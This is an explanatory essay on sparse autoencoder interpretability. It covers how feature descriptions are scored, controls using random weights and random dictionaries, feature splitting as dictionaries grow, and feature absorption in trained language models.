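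In the real data, many features had weighted scores very close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The researchers suggested that this was because neurons are active more often. On random examples, 54% of the neurons' activations were zero, compared with 88% of the features', so the random text also tested whether Claude could predict when a neuron was active. The researchers also pointed out that the weighting favours descriptions of what a feature does not respond to, since predicting zero nearly everywhere can score highly.

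These are good reasons not to rank features by the weighted score, but that score does expose a limitation of the unweighted one. In the invented case, if the false alarms continued at one token in 90, more than 99% of the tokens that the description picked out in ordinary text would be wrong. But ninety random tokens are far too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A description with none among them might still produce one every thousand tokens, which would be ten times as often as the feature is active. The unweighted scores show that Claude's descriptions fit a feature's activations and distinguish them from some near misses, but not that anyone could use the descriptions to find those activations in a large body of text.

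### Judging which tokens should follow

A description should explain a feature's logit weights as well as its activations, so the researchers also tested the descriptions against those weights. They gave Claude a feature's description and 100 vocabulary tokens. Half the tokens were random, and half ranked roughly 10th to 60th by logit weight. The researchers left out the top ten because Claude had seen them when it wrote the description. Claude then judged whether each token would plausibly come next after the feature had been active.

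Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%. The gap between the medians is wider, at 74% and 53%, because a minority of higher-scoring neurons raised the neuron average.

The test is hard for features that strongly promote only a few tokens. Feature A/1/3949, which is active on the abbreviation for *PLOS ONE*, strongly promotes only the full stop, which the test leaves out because it is in the top ten. The next fifty tokens probably reflect interference from other features, so even a perfect description of A/1/3949 would do little better than chance on them. The test suits a feature for Arabic script much better, because that feature promotes many related tokens. The average of 74% may therefore understate how well Claude's descriptions fit the features with narrow effects.

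### A model that had learned nothing

A readable feature might reflect a regularity in the text rather than something the model learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of model A's weight matrices, which kept the same numbers but destroyed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations and scored its features in the same three ways.

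| Test | Features of A/1 | Neurons of model A | Features of the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand scoring | Median 12 of 14 | Median 0 | One group at 0, another above 0 but below A/1 |
| Predicting activations | Higher than neurons | Lowest | Highest median |
| Judging next tokens (median) | 74% | 53% | 50% |

The researchers traced the surprising result in the middle row to features that detect a single token. They called a feature "single-token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its strongest interval. The shuffled model had many of these, including features for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Shuffling the weights preserves information about which token is present, because every occurrence of "file" still starts from the same row of numbers. The shuffled model's single-token features were also purer than those of A/1, with many responding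 to the same token even at their weakest activations.

The test gives its highest scores to the simplest features, such as those that are active on a single word wherever it occurs. If the word is "file", Claude only needs to name it, and the 20 examples of the token in other contexts, which are meant to be difficult, become easy, whereas for the feature that responds to "the" in text about machine learning, Claude has to recognise the subject from nine tokens.

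Without the single-token features, the order reversed. A/1's remaining features scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as poorly as neurons. Many of the shuffled model's features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code or LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics), and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense.

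The hand scores were less misleading because the rubric includes logit weights. A shuffled model's logit weights are meaningless, so even a perfect detector of the word "file" loses the three points available for them and can score at most 11, one less than the median interval of A/1.

For the same reason, the test on next tokens had to fall to chance, or 50%. A shuffled output matrix cannot link "file" to the words that tend to follow it. This is also why the 74% for A/1 is the stronger evidence. The autoencoder never trained on the model's predictions, so a description that fits both the feature's activations and its logit weights reflects something the model learned in training.

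The comparison with neurons also holds up after the control, because features and neurons came from the same trained model and the advantage of features did not depend only on single tokens. But the control shows that the median activation score by itself is not evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues concluded in their main text that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. They report the shuffled model's higher median only in an appendix, where they say that the model's many single-token features fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset.

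A single-token feature in A/1 may still be useful to the model, even if the text alone could have produced it. For example, a dictionary might find a feature for "file" in a model with random weights, but the trained model can use that feature to predict the words that follow.

### Random weights in larger models

The 2023 control used one small model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

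- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained input and output matrices left in place;
- a control that gave each occurrence of a token a fresh set of random numbers, so that not even the identity of the token was available.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, described 100 features from each dictionary. In the main test, which was simpler than predicting activations, it read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random-weights versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random-weights versions did relatively worse.

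Heap and colleagues contrast this with the 2023 study, writing that its automated scores distinguished effectively between trained and random one-layer models. The scores did so in the test on next tokens, but in the test on activations the shuffled model had the higher median, so the two studies agree more than Heap and colleagues suggest.

They also agree on the likely cause. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that it all fell on one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Features of random models generally scored worse the more tokens they covered. Only the trained models had features that covered many tokens and still fitted a description well.

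Some descriptions missed even simple patterns. In one randomised model, a feature's strongest examples all contained the token "Stark", from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only the description would have thought the feature represented an abstract concept rather than a single token.

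Part of the explanation for the random models' scores may be that random weights preserve sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, written *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A random matrix *W* turns it into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not the sparse list *z*, which a dictionary could in principle recover. ReLU breaks this exact relation, but in experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of small random networks still looked sparse, even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore also add some sparse structure of their own. The researchers left open which effect matters more in transformers.

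Single-token features were probably easier to find in the residual stream than in an MLP layer, because the stream starts as the code for the current token. Text may also be a special case. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which dictionaries recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept need not be rare in the way a word like "serendipitous" is.

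According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks seem to have accepted the results as valid but partly a product of the scoring pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind can fail to show that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones, not that the dictionaries find nothing more.

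### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the dictionary to see whether learning good directions matters for the usual scores.

They began with artificial data in which each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four recent types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, so the directions were recoverable. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

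For real activations, they used the residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on 500 million tokens. They compared an ordinary dictionary with three restricted ones. In the frozen decoder, each feature keeps the same random direction throughout training. In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

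These are the results for one common type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, with 160 features active per token on average:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle column of scores gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment or programming language. The last column measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

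As a test of readability, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each dictionary, then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature (half did). Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) overstates these results when it summarises them as random baselines matching trained autoencoders. In the headline figures from Korznikov and colleagues, restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 against the trained dictionary's 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But those two scores came from different restricted dictionaries, and none of the three matched the trained one on every measure. Across two types of autoencoder and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly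 better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts, and 20 of 30 for editing facts.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can move every feature much closer to a useful direction than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that one of their restricted directions is almost certain not to reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given target, but this does not rule out a similarity of 0.6.

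Another problem with using readability to test directions is that the score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and both frozen-decoder versions could still train their encoders. A trained encoder can make a feature readable whatever its decoder direction. The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant control for readability, and the trained dictionary clearly does better than it. Still, nearly a third of features with random encoders scored above 0.7, which is uncomfortably high. A random direction with a high threshold may select a few unusual inputs that happen to have something in common.

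A different kind of test separates trained and random dictionaries more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, in knowledge graphs and between languages. It compares a trained dictionary of 131,072 features with a random encoder of the same width and sparsity. Each one's score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct match, so always ranking it second would give 0.5. The trained dictionary was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.55 in formal mathematics, and tied in the other. In the main comparison, the random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. These results show that training the dictionary captured structure that a random one missed, though not that the trained features are individually meaningful.

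### What a high score is evidence for

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these results as part of a wider pattern. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends comparing every finding with what the same method produces on a randomised network, and calls this a low bar. It also warns against measuring one thing and claiming another, such as taking evidence that a network's activations contain a concept as proof that the network uses the concept in its computation.

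Researchers still use automated scores to compare models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a model built so that few neurons are active at once, against 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would score 0.5. The difference is large, and the researchers also examined 20 neurons by hand. But neurons that each detected one token would score well too, so the score alone isn't enough to tell what kind of neuron the new design produced. Bills and colleagues made a useful comparison for this in 2023, between their explanations and a table of each neuron's average activation on every token. The table shows how well one can predict a neuron without considering context.

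A high automated score shows that a short description predicts where a feature is active in text like the test examples. To show that the feature depends on training, its score has to beat those of features from a random model, preferably excluding single-token features. Showing that the model uses the feature takes evidence from the outputs, such as logit weights that fit the description or the ablations that Bricken and colleagues ran on their four chosen features. The scores, examples and logit weights for A/1 are online, so a reader can make some of these checks for any feature in the dictionary. A feature with a high activation score may reflect the Pile more than model A if its top examples all share one token and its logit weights make no sense.

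## How features split as the dictionary grows

The scores for A/1 all describe one dictionary, of a size the researchers chose. Bricken and colleagues found one feature specific to base64 among the 512 in A/0, three among the 4,096 in A/1 and many more among the 16,384 in A/2. Features for Arabic script and other contexts multiplied in the same way. The researchers used the term feature splitting for this pattern, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of a smaller dictionary's one broad feature. They trained each dictionary separately and matched the features afterwards, so no feature literally divides.

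### One base64 feature becomes three

In A/0, feature A/0/45 seems to be active on every token of base64 text. In A/1, three features together seem to cover the same tokens. The split looked like a fault in the method at first, because all three features made plausible base64 tokens such as "zf" and "Gp" more likely, and A/1/2357, which the researchers had tested in detail, was inactive on some base64 text for no obvious reason.

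Two of the three follow simple rules. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on single digits. Their logit weights favour largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. The researchers traced this difference to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. It would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The character after a single-digit token therefore can't be a digit, even in a random string.

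Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits. In a simplified case, a model that predicted one character at a time, treated all 64 as equally likely and ignored the rule would waste about 16% of its probability on digits after every lone digit. Spreading that probability evenly over the other 54 characters would lower its loss there by ln(64/54), or about 0.17 nats.

The tokens that activated the remaining feature, A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it activated strongly on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 writes three bytes, or 24 bits, as four characters of six bits each. In ASCII, a standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation, a space is 00100000. Three spaces regroup as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. The researchers suspected that the feature was active on base64 that encodes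 readable text.

They checked this by decoding the examples that activated each feature most. An excerpt can start in the middle of a group of four characters, and decoding from the wrong place gives nonsense, so they looked for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. The top examples for A/1/1544 contained encoded text, while those for the other two features did not. Searching for the best stretch makes it more likely to find printable characters by chance, but long runs of them are still rare. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so six random bytes are all printable about once in 400 tries.

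Recognising base64 that encodes ASCII text could also help with prediction. Every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so the first base64 character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of a to f, which is half of the 64 possible characters.

Bricken and colleagues valued this case because nobody would have thought to look for a distinction between kinds of base64. For larger models, they suggested first using a small dictionary to find the broad categories, then a larger one to find the details.

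### Linking and mapping the features

To trace such families without reading thousands of examples, the researchers needed a measure that links a broad feature to a narrow one. Ordinary cosine similarity does this badly. Suppose a broad feature has an activation of 1 on 1,000 tokens, a narrow one has an activation of 1 on 50 of those tokens, and both are 0 everywhere else. The cosine similarity of their activations is 50/√(1,000 × 50), or about 0.22, even though the narrow feature is active only where the broad one is.

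The researchers therefore computed the similarity of features *f* and *g* using only the tokens on which *f* is active:

Σ *f*(*t*) *g*(*t*) / [ √Σ *f*(*t*)² × √Σ *g*(*t*)² ]

They then repeated the calculation on the tokens where *g* is active and kept the larger result. In the example, restricting the sums to the narrow feature's 50 tokens gives a similarity of 1. They drew a link wherever the larger result was above about 0.4 and left out the ultralow density features.

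Anthropic's researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 to get a graph small enough to draw that still showed the variety of splitting. This threshold is lenient. If all activations were the same size, an overlap on 16% of the rarer feature's tokens would be enough for a link, because the measure would equal the square root of that share. A link therefore shows that two features are related, but not that the larger dictionary has split one to produce the other.

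The researchers also compared the features' directions using UMAP, a method that places points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Each feature was a point given by its 512 decoder weights, and the angle between two features' directions determined how near they were. One map covers A/0 and A/1, and another adds A/2. Features for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts formed tight clusters, so features with similar meanings tend to have similar directions.

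This changed the team's picture of superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, features mostly repelled one another and spread out roughly evenly, which keeps interference low. In the dictionaries, some features formed clumps instead. Features might clump because they tend to be active together, but Bricken and colleagues thought a more important reason was that they have similar effects. For example, several features might respond to full stops in different kinds of text. They would all need to favour a space and a capital letter next, so they would push the neurons in much the same direction.

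### From mathematics to gravitation

The researchers' main worked example of splitting starts with three features in A/0 that respond to technical writing. One of them, A/0/341, is most active on "the" in mathematical prose. It is also active on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", so it might be better described as predicting the rest of a noun phrase in mathematics. The related features in A/2 respond to particular subjects and make words from those subjects more likely.

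| Feature | Context | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Larger dictionaries also separated "the" from "a", because slightly different noun phrases follow each. The fit between each subject and its vocabulary is good evidence that these divisions reflect something in the model's activations and aren't arbitrary.

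A feature in one dictionary may have several relatives in the next larger one, and a feature in the larger dictionary may also have several relatives in the smaller one, so the links do not form a tree. Because the threshold is so lenient, some of these merges could be slight overlaps, but later work on another model found merging with a stricter threshold.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing. Features tended to improve the reconstruction when their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller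 dictionary. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768.

Other features in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Its "blue square" feature is a split of both "blue" and "square".

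Many features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist. Comparing activations instead of directions gave figures of 60% and 66%.

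A larger dictionary can be harder to use when a broad feature disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. Each new feature is easy to interpret, but if the model treats punctuation as one category, no single feature represents that category any more.

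### Features for a single token

Splitting also offered an explanation for the single-token features that had done so well in the shuffled model. Small dictionaries of the trained model also contain many of these features, each strongly active wherever a particular token occurs. They seemed redundant there, because the direct path from input token to output can already learn, for example, which tokens usually follow "file" without the MLP layer.

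The researchers give the example of a feature for " P", the first token of words such as "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits them after the first letter. In larger dictionaries they found many features for " P", each active in a different context and with different effects on the next token. They concluded that the model had learned many units for P in particular contexts, which a small dictionary merged into one feature, and had never learned a unit for the letter P in general.

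This evidence is weaker than that for base64, because the researchers found the narrower " P" features by hand and not with their similarity measure. *Tokenized SAEs* offers another explanation, based on the autoencoder's training data. Single tokens and pairs of tokens recur constantly, while any particular wider context is rare, so an autoencoder reduces its error most by learning to reconstruct the common tokens. If a lookup table with one stored vector per token is added, the features no longer have to do this. With the table, autoencoders for GPT-2 Small generally reached the same loss about eight times faster.

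The two explanations are compatible. A dictionary with few features would cover the most frequent patterns first, and with more features it could separate the contexts.

Many features in newer, larger models also depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most on average. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the highly ranked features it examined drew more than half of their activation from those tokens.

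### Is "the in physics" one unit?

The most common products of splitting are token-in-context features, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", and similar families for "a", "of" and full stops. Bricken and colleagues had not expected token-in-context features. Some are easy to justify, such as separate features for "die" in German, where it is an article, and in English, where it is a verb. It is less clear why a model would have separate features for "the" in physics and mathematics, where its meaning is the same.

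The model may represent "the" and physics separately, and the autoencoder may combine them into one feature. This would be a compositional code, in which a few reusable parts describe many cases. Alternatively, the model itself may have a unit for "the" in physics, which would be a local code. For 100 tokens and 100 subjects, a compositional code needs 200 units, with two active at a time, while a local code needs 10,000, with one active.

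The L1 penalty favors fusing features that occur together, because one feature that fits the combination well is penalized less than two general ones. If the features for "the" and for physics have perpendicular directions and equal activations, replacing them with a single feature for "the" in physics text cuts the penalty by about 29%. Each combination needs an extra feature, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these.

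*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes penalizing the extra features too. In its toy example, a dictionary can represent two yes-or-no properties, A and B, with two features, or it can add a third for cases where both hold. The third feature always makes the activations sparser, but it shortens the total description of the data only if A and B occur together often enough. By that standard, a separate feature for "the" in physics would be justified only if it were common enough.

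*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a related reason for splitting from the conditions that a fully trained dictionary must meet. A set of features is stable if switching one off leaves the others free to take any of their usual values. A broad feature and a narrow one inside it fail this test, because whenever "mathematics" is off, "algebra" must be off too. Splitting can therefore be the best solution to the autoencoder's training problem rather than a sign that training went wrong.

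Despite the penalty, Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably does store such combinations to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions. If "the" and physics had only separate units, their effects on the logits would add. Suppose the ideal change to the logit of "Lagrangian" is 0 after "the" in general, 1 in physics text in general, and 4 after "the" in physics text. In that last case the separate units add up to only 1, and only a unit for the combination can add the missing 3 without changing the other cases.

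An MLP layer is well suited to detecting a particular token in a particular context. If *a* is 1 when the token is "the", *c* is 1 in physics text, and each is 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *c* − 1) is active only for "the" in physics text. The rest of a one-layer model can already add separate effects for the token and its context, so it would make sense for the MLP layer to specialise in combinations.

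The features in the mathematics family predict different words, but that doesn't show they are more than sums of other features. Logit weights depend linearly on a feature's direction, so the sum of the "the" and "machine learning" directions would have the sum of their logit weights. It would probably also make "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

Later studies show that the sparsity setting matters a great deal. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that are active together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. One group in Gemma responds to the token " of" in expressions of quantity. One feature in the group is active in every case, and others mark "some of" and "all of". Intermediate phrases activate both the "some of" and "all of" features, the first more strongly for "many of" and the second more strongly for "almost all of", so the dictionary describes these phrases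 by combining features. That dictionary had about 80 features active per token. In another dictionary for the same layer, with only 22 active per token, a similar group fell into much more distinct categories. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so the change towards a local code came from the autoencoder.

Peng and colleagues report a similar effect of sparsity. Their smallest dictionary had a feature for the prefix "a" that caught 96% of cases beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 features, the best match for "a" caught only 24% and 34%, because "ab" and "ap" had their own features. At 131,072 features, a general "a" feature reappeared alongside the narrow ones and caught 95% and 93%. But the larger dictionaries could also use more features on each text. When the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many, the broad feature no longer disappeared.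 They concluded that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting.

The directions also became less alike. Among the features for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest. If the clumps on the 2023 map have the same cause, their features may look alike because each still contains a share of some common part. However, these results come from embedding models, which don't predict the next token, so they don't test the argument that combinations make predictions sharper.

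A weak L1 penalty can also increase the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks of 64 neurons on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the measured number of features levelled off under a moderate penalty but kept rising at every size tested under a very weak one. Loosening the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will find the model's own units.

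To take fused features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small. The second autoencoder represented each feature as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary small dictionary.

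We would expect this if large dictionaries fuse broader units. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be error or whatever is specific to Einstein. A real unit for "the" in physics would leave the same kind of remainder.

Better reconstruction doesn't show which of the two codes model A uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simple distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed features achieve a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two. A more direct test, which doesn't need a dictionary, would be to average the MLP layer's effect on the logits over "the" in physics text, and compare it with the sum of the average effects of "the" and of physics text. If the effect for "the" in physics text consistently raised the logits of words such as "gauge" and "Lagrangian" by more than that sum, model A would be computing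 something specific to the combination.

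## Whether there is a complete list of features to find

If dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, it is unclear which, if any, lists the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size. On this account, the model packs similar members of the set closely together, and a dictionary with too few features returns broader ones that respond to roughly the same inputs. The single base64 feature in A/0 would then stand in for all the narrower ones in A/1 and A/2.

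If the conjecture is right, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little harm. A small dictionary would summarise a large one, which would help with models too big to catalogue in detail.

The conjecture combines two claims, and the first could be true even if the second is false. The first is that the features stabilize as the dictionary grows. The second is that these stable features are the underlying features, the units that the model uses.

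### Rarer features in larger runs

The researchers plotted feature densities for all the runs on model A and found that larger dictionaries contained more features, including rarer ones. They concluded that they had not exhausted the one-layer model's features, even with a dictionary of 131,072.

Some features that appeared only in the larger runs are very narrow. In A/4, a series of features seems to have memorised part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", standard legal language at the top of files in many open-source programs. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find features this specific in a model with 512 neurons.

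Rarer features are not always new, because splitting a feature also produces rarer ones. If a feature for "the" is active on one token in 30 and a larger dictionary divides it evenly into a hundred, each of the hundred is active on one token in 3,000, and together they cover only the tokens that the original did. Many of the rarest features in very wide dictionaries also belong to the ultralow density cluster and probably represent nothing.

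The amount of training data also limits which features an autoencoder can find. Among 8 billion activation vectors, a feature that occurs on one token in ten million appears about 800 times, while a feature that occurs on one in a billion appears about eight times. An autoencoder would struggle to learn a feature from eight examples, however large its dictionary was. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) likewise called their features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, incomplete, although their largest dictionary had about 34 million.

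### Families with no natural number of members

Bricken and colleagues also doubted that a "correct number of features" is always well defined. A feature is a single direction whose activation measures only how strongly something is present. A model might instead represent some things as positions on a curve or surface, which they call a feature manifold. They suggested that some manifolds cannot be uniquely described by a finite set of directions, and that this might be why features kept splitting.

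A hypothetical model that represents the date as a position on a circle, with December next to January, would have no complete list of features. Two coordinates describe every date, but a dictionary has to cover the circle with separate directions because its activations can't be negative. With twelve evenly spaced features, it can rebuild a date midway between two of them by activating both, but the L1 penalty is 3.5% higher than if that date had its own feature. With 24 features, the excess is 0.9%. Adding more features keeps lowering the penalty, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

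Later studies have found shapes of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, reports that Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. It also says that Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder on curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B. Individual features responded to local stretches of a curve, and reconstruction kept improving until the dictionaries used far more features than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, most dictionaries learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Someone could describe each of these features accurately without noticing that they belong to one curve.

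But a circle does not prove that the features form a continuous family. According to the same survey, Prieto and colleagues obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. A circle of months might therefore consist of twelve separate features, in which case a dictionary with twelve features would be right.

### How a general feature falls silent

Even if a model has a small, definite set of underlying features, the L1 penalty can keep a dictionary from listing them. Suppose one feature represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short", and their directions, *g* and *s*, are perpendicular and have length 1. Since "short" starts with S, the second feature is never active without the first. On the word "short", the model's activation vector is *g* + *s*.

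For the word "short", a dictionary with separate features for *g* and *s* gives each an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single merged feature with the direction (*g* + *s*)/√2 can reproduce the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the merged feature is active on "short" and the general feature is not. The general feature is still active on "snake" and "sand", so it looks like a feature for words that start with S, with "short" as an unexplained exception.

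The saving is the same as for "the" in physics text. Although the dictionary needed an extra feature in that case, because "the" and physics each occur without the other, it doesn't need one here. "Short" never appears without its first letter, so the merged feature can replace the specific one. The encoder can handle this too, because if the general feature has encoder weights *g* − *s*, it gets a sum of 1 when only *g* is present and 0 when both *g* and *s* are.

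Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved a version of it. They considered a family of dictionaries that move from separate features to a merged one as a number δ goes from 0 to 1. Every member of the family reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the average penalty is

*p*<sub>both</sub>(2 − δ) + *p*<sub>general</sub>

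where *p*<sub>both</sub> is the probability that both underlying features are active and *p*<sub>general</sub> is the probability that only the general one is. The penalty falls as δ rises, as long as the specific underlying feature ever occurs. The proof does not fix the length of the dictionary's directions, so the cost of an input with both falls from 2 to 1. Under the 2023 rule that every direction has length 1, the cost would be 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41.

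They then trained autoencoders with four features on artificial data made from four known, perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), the general feature did not activate on inputs that contained both. The effect was partial when the specific direction occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general feature's activation was then 0.67 on inputs that contained both, compared with 1 when the general direction occurred alone.

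### First letters in trained models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model by studying the first letter of a word, because they could always know the right answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and published dictionaries of two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property in the model's activations, and compared it with the dictionary feature that matched it best. The probes identified first letters better than the features from any of the dictionaries did.

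In one dictionary, a feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. Both missed cases and false alarms lower this score, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The feature was active on most of the S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

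Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature in this dictionary carries the information that the word starts with S.

Ordinary splitting does less harm than absorption. Another dictionary had separate features for lowercase "l" and capital "L" at the start of a word, and a reader who found both would have the whole concept. Absorption leaves a feature with exceptions that follow no visible rule and don't show up in the texts that activate it most strongly.

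Chanin and colleagues also measured how common absorption is by looking for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but on which no feature for that letter activated. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if another feature clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with both the size and the sparsity of the dictionary. According to the September 2026 survey, the highest average rates were about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly.

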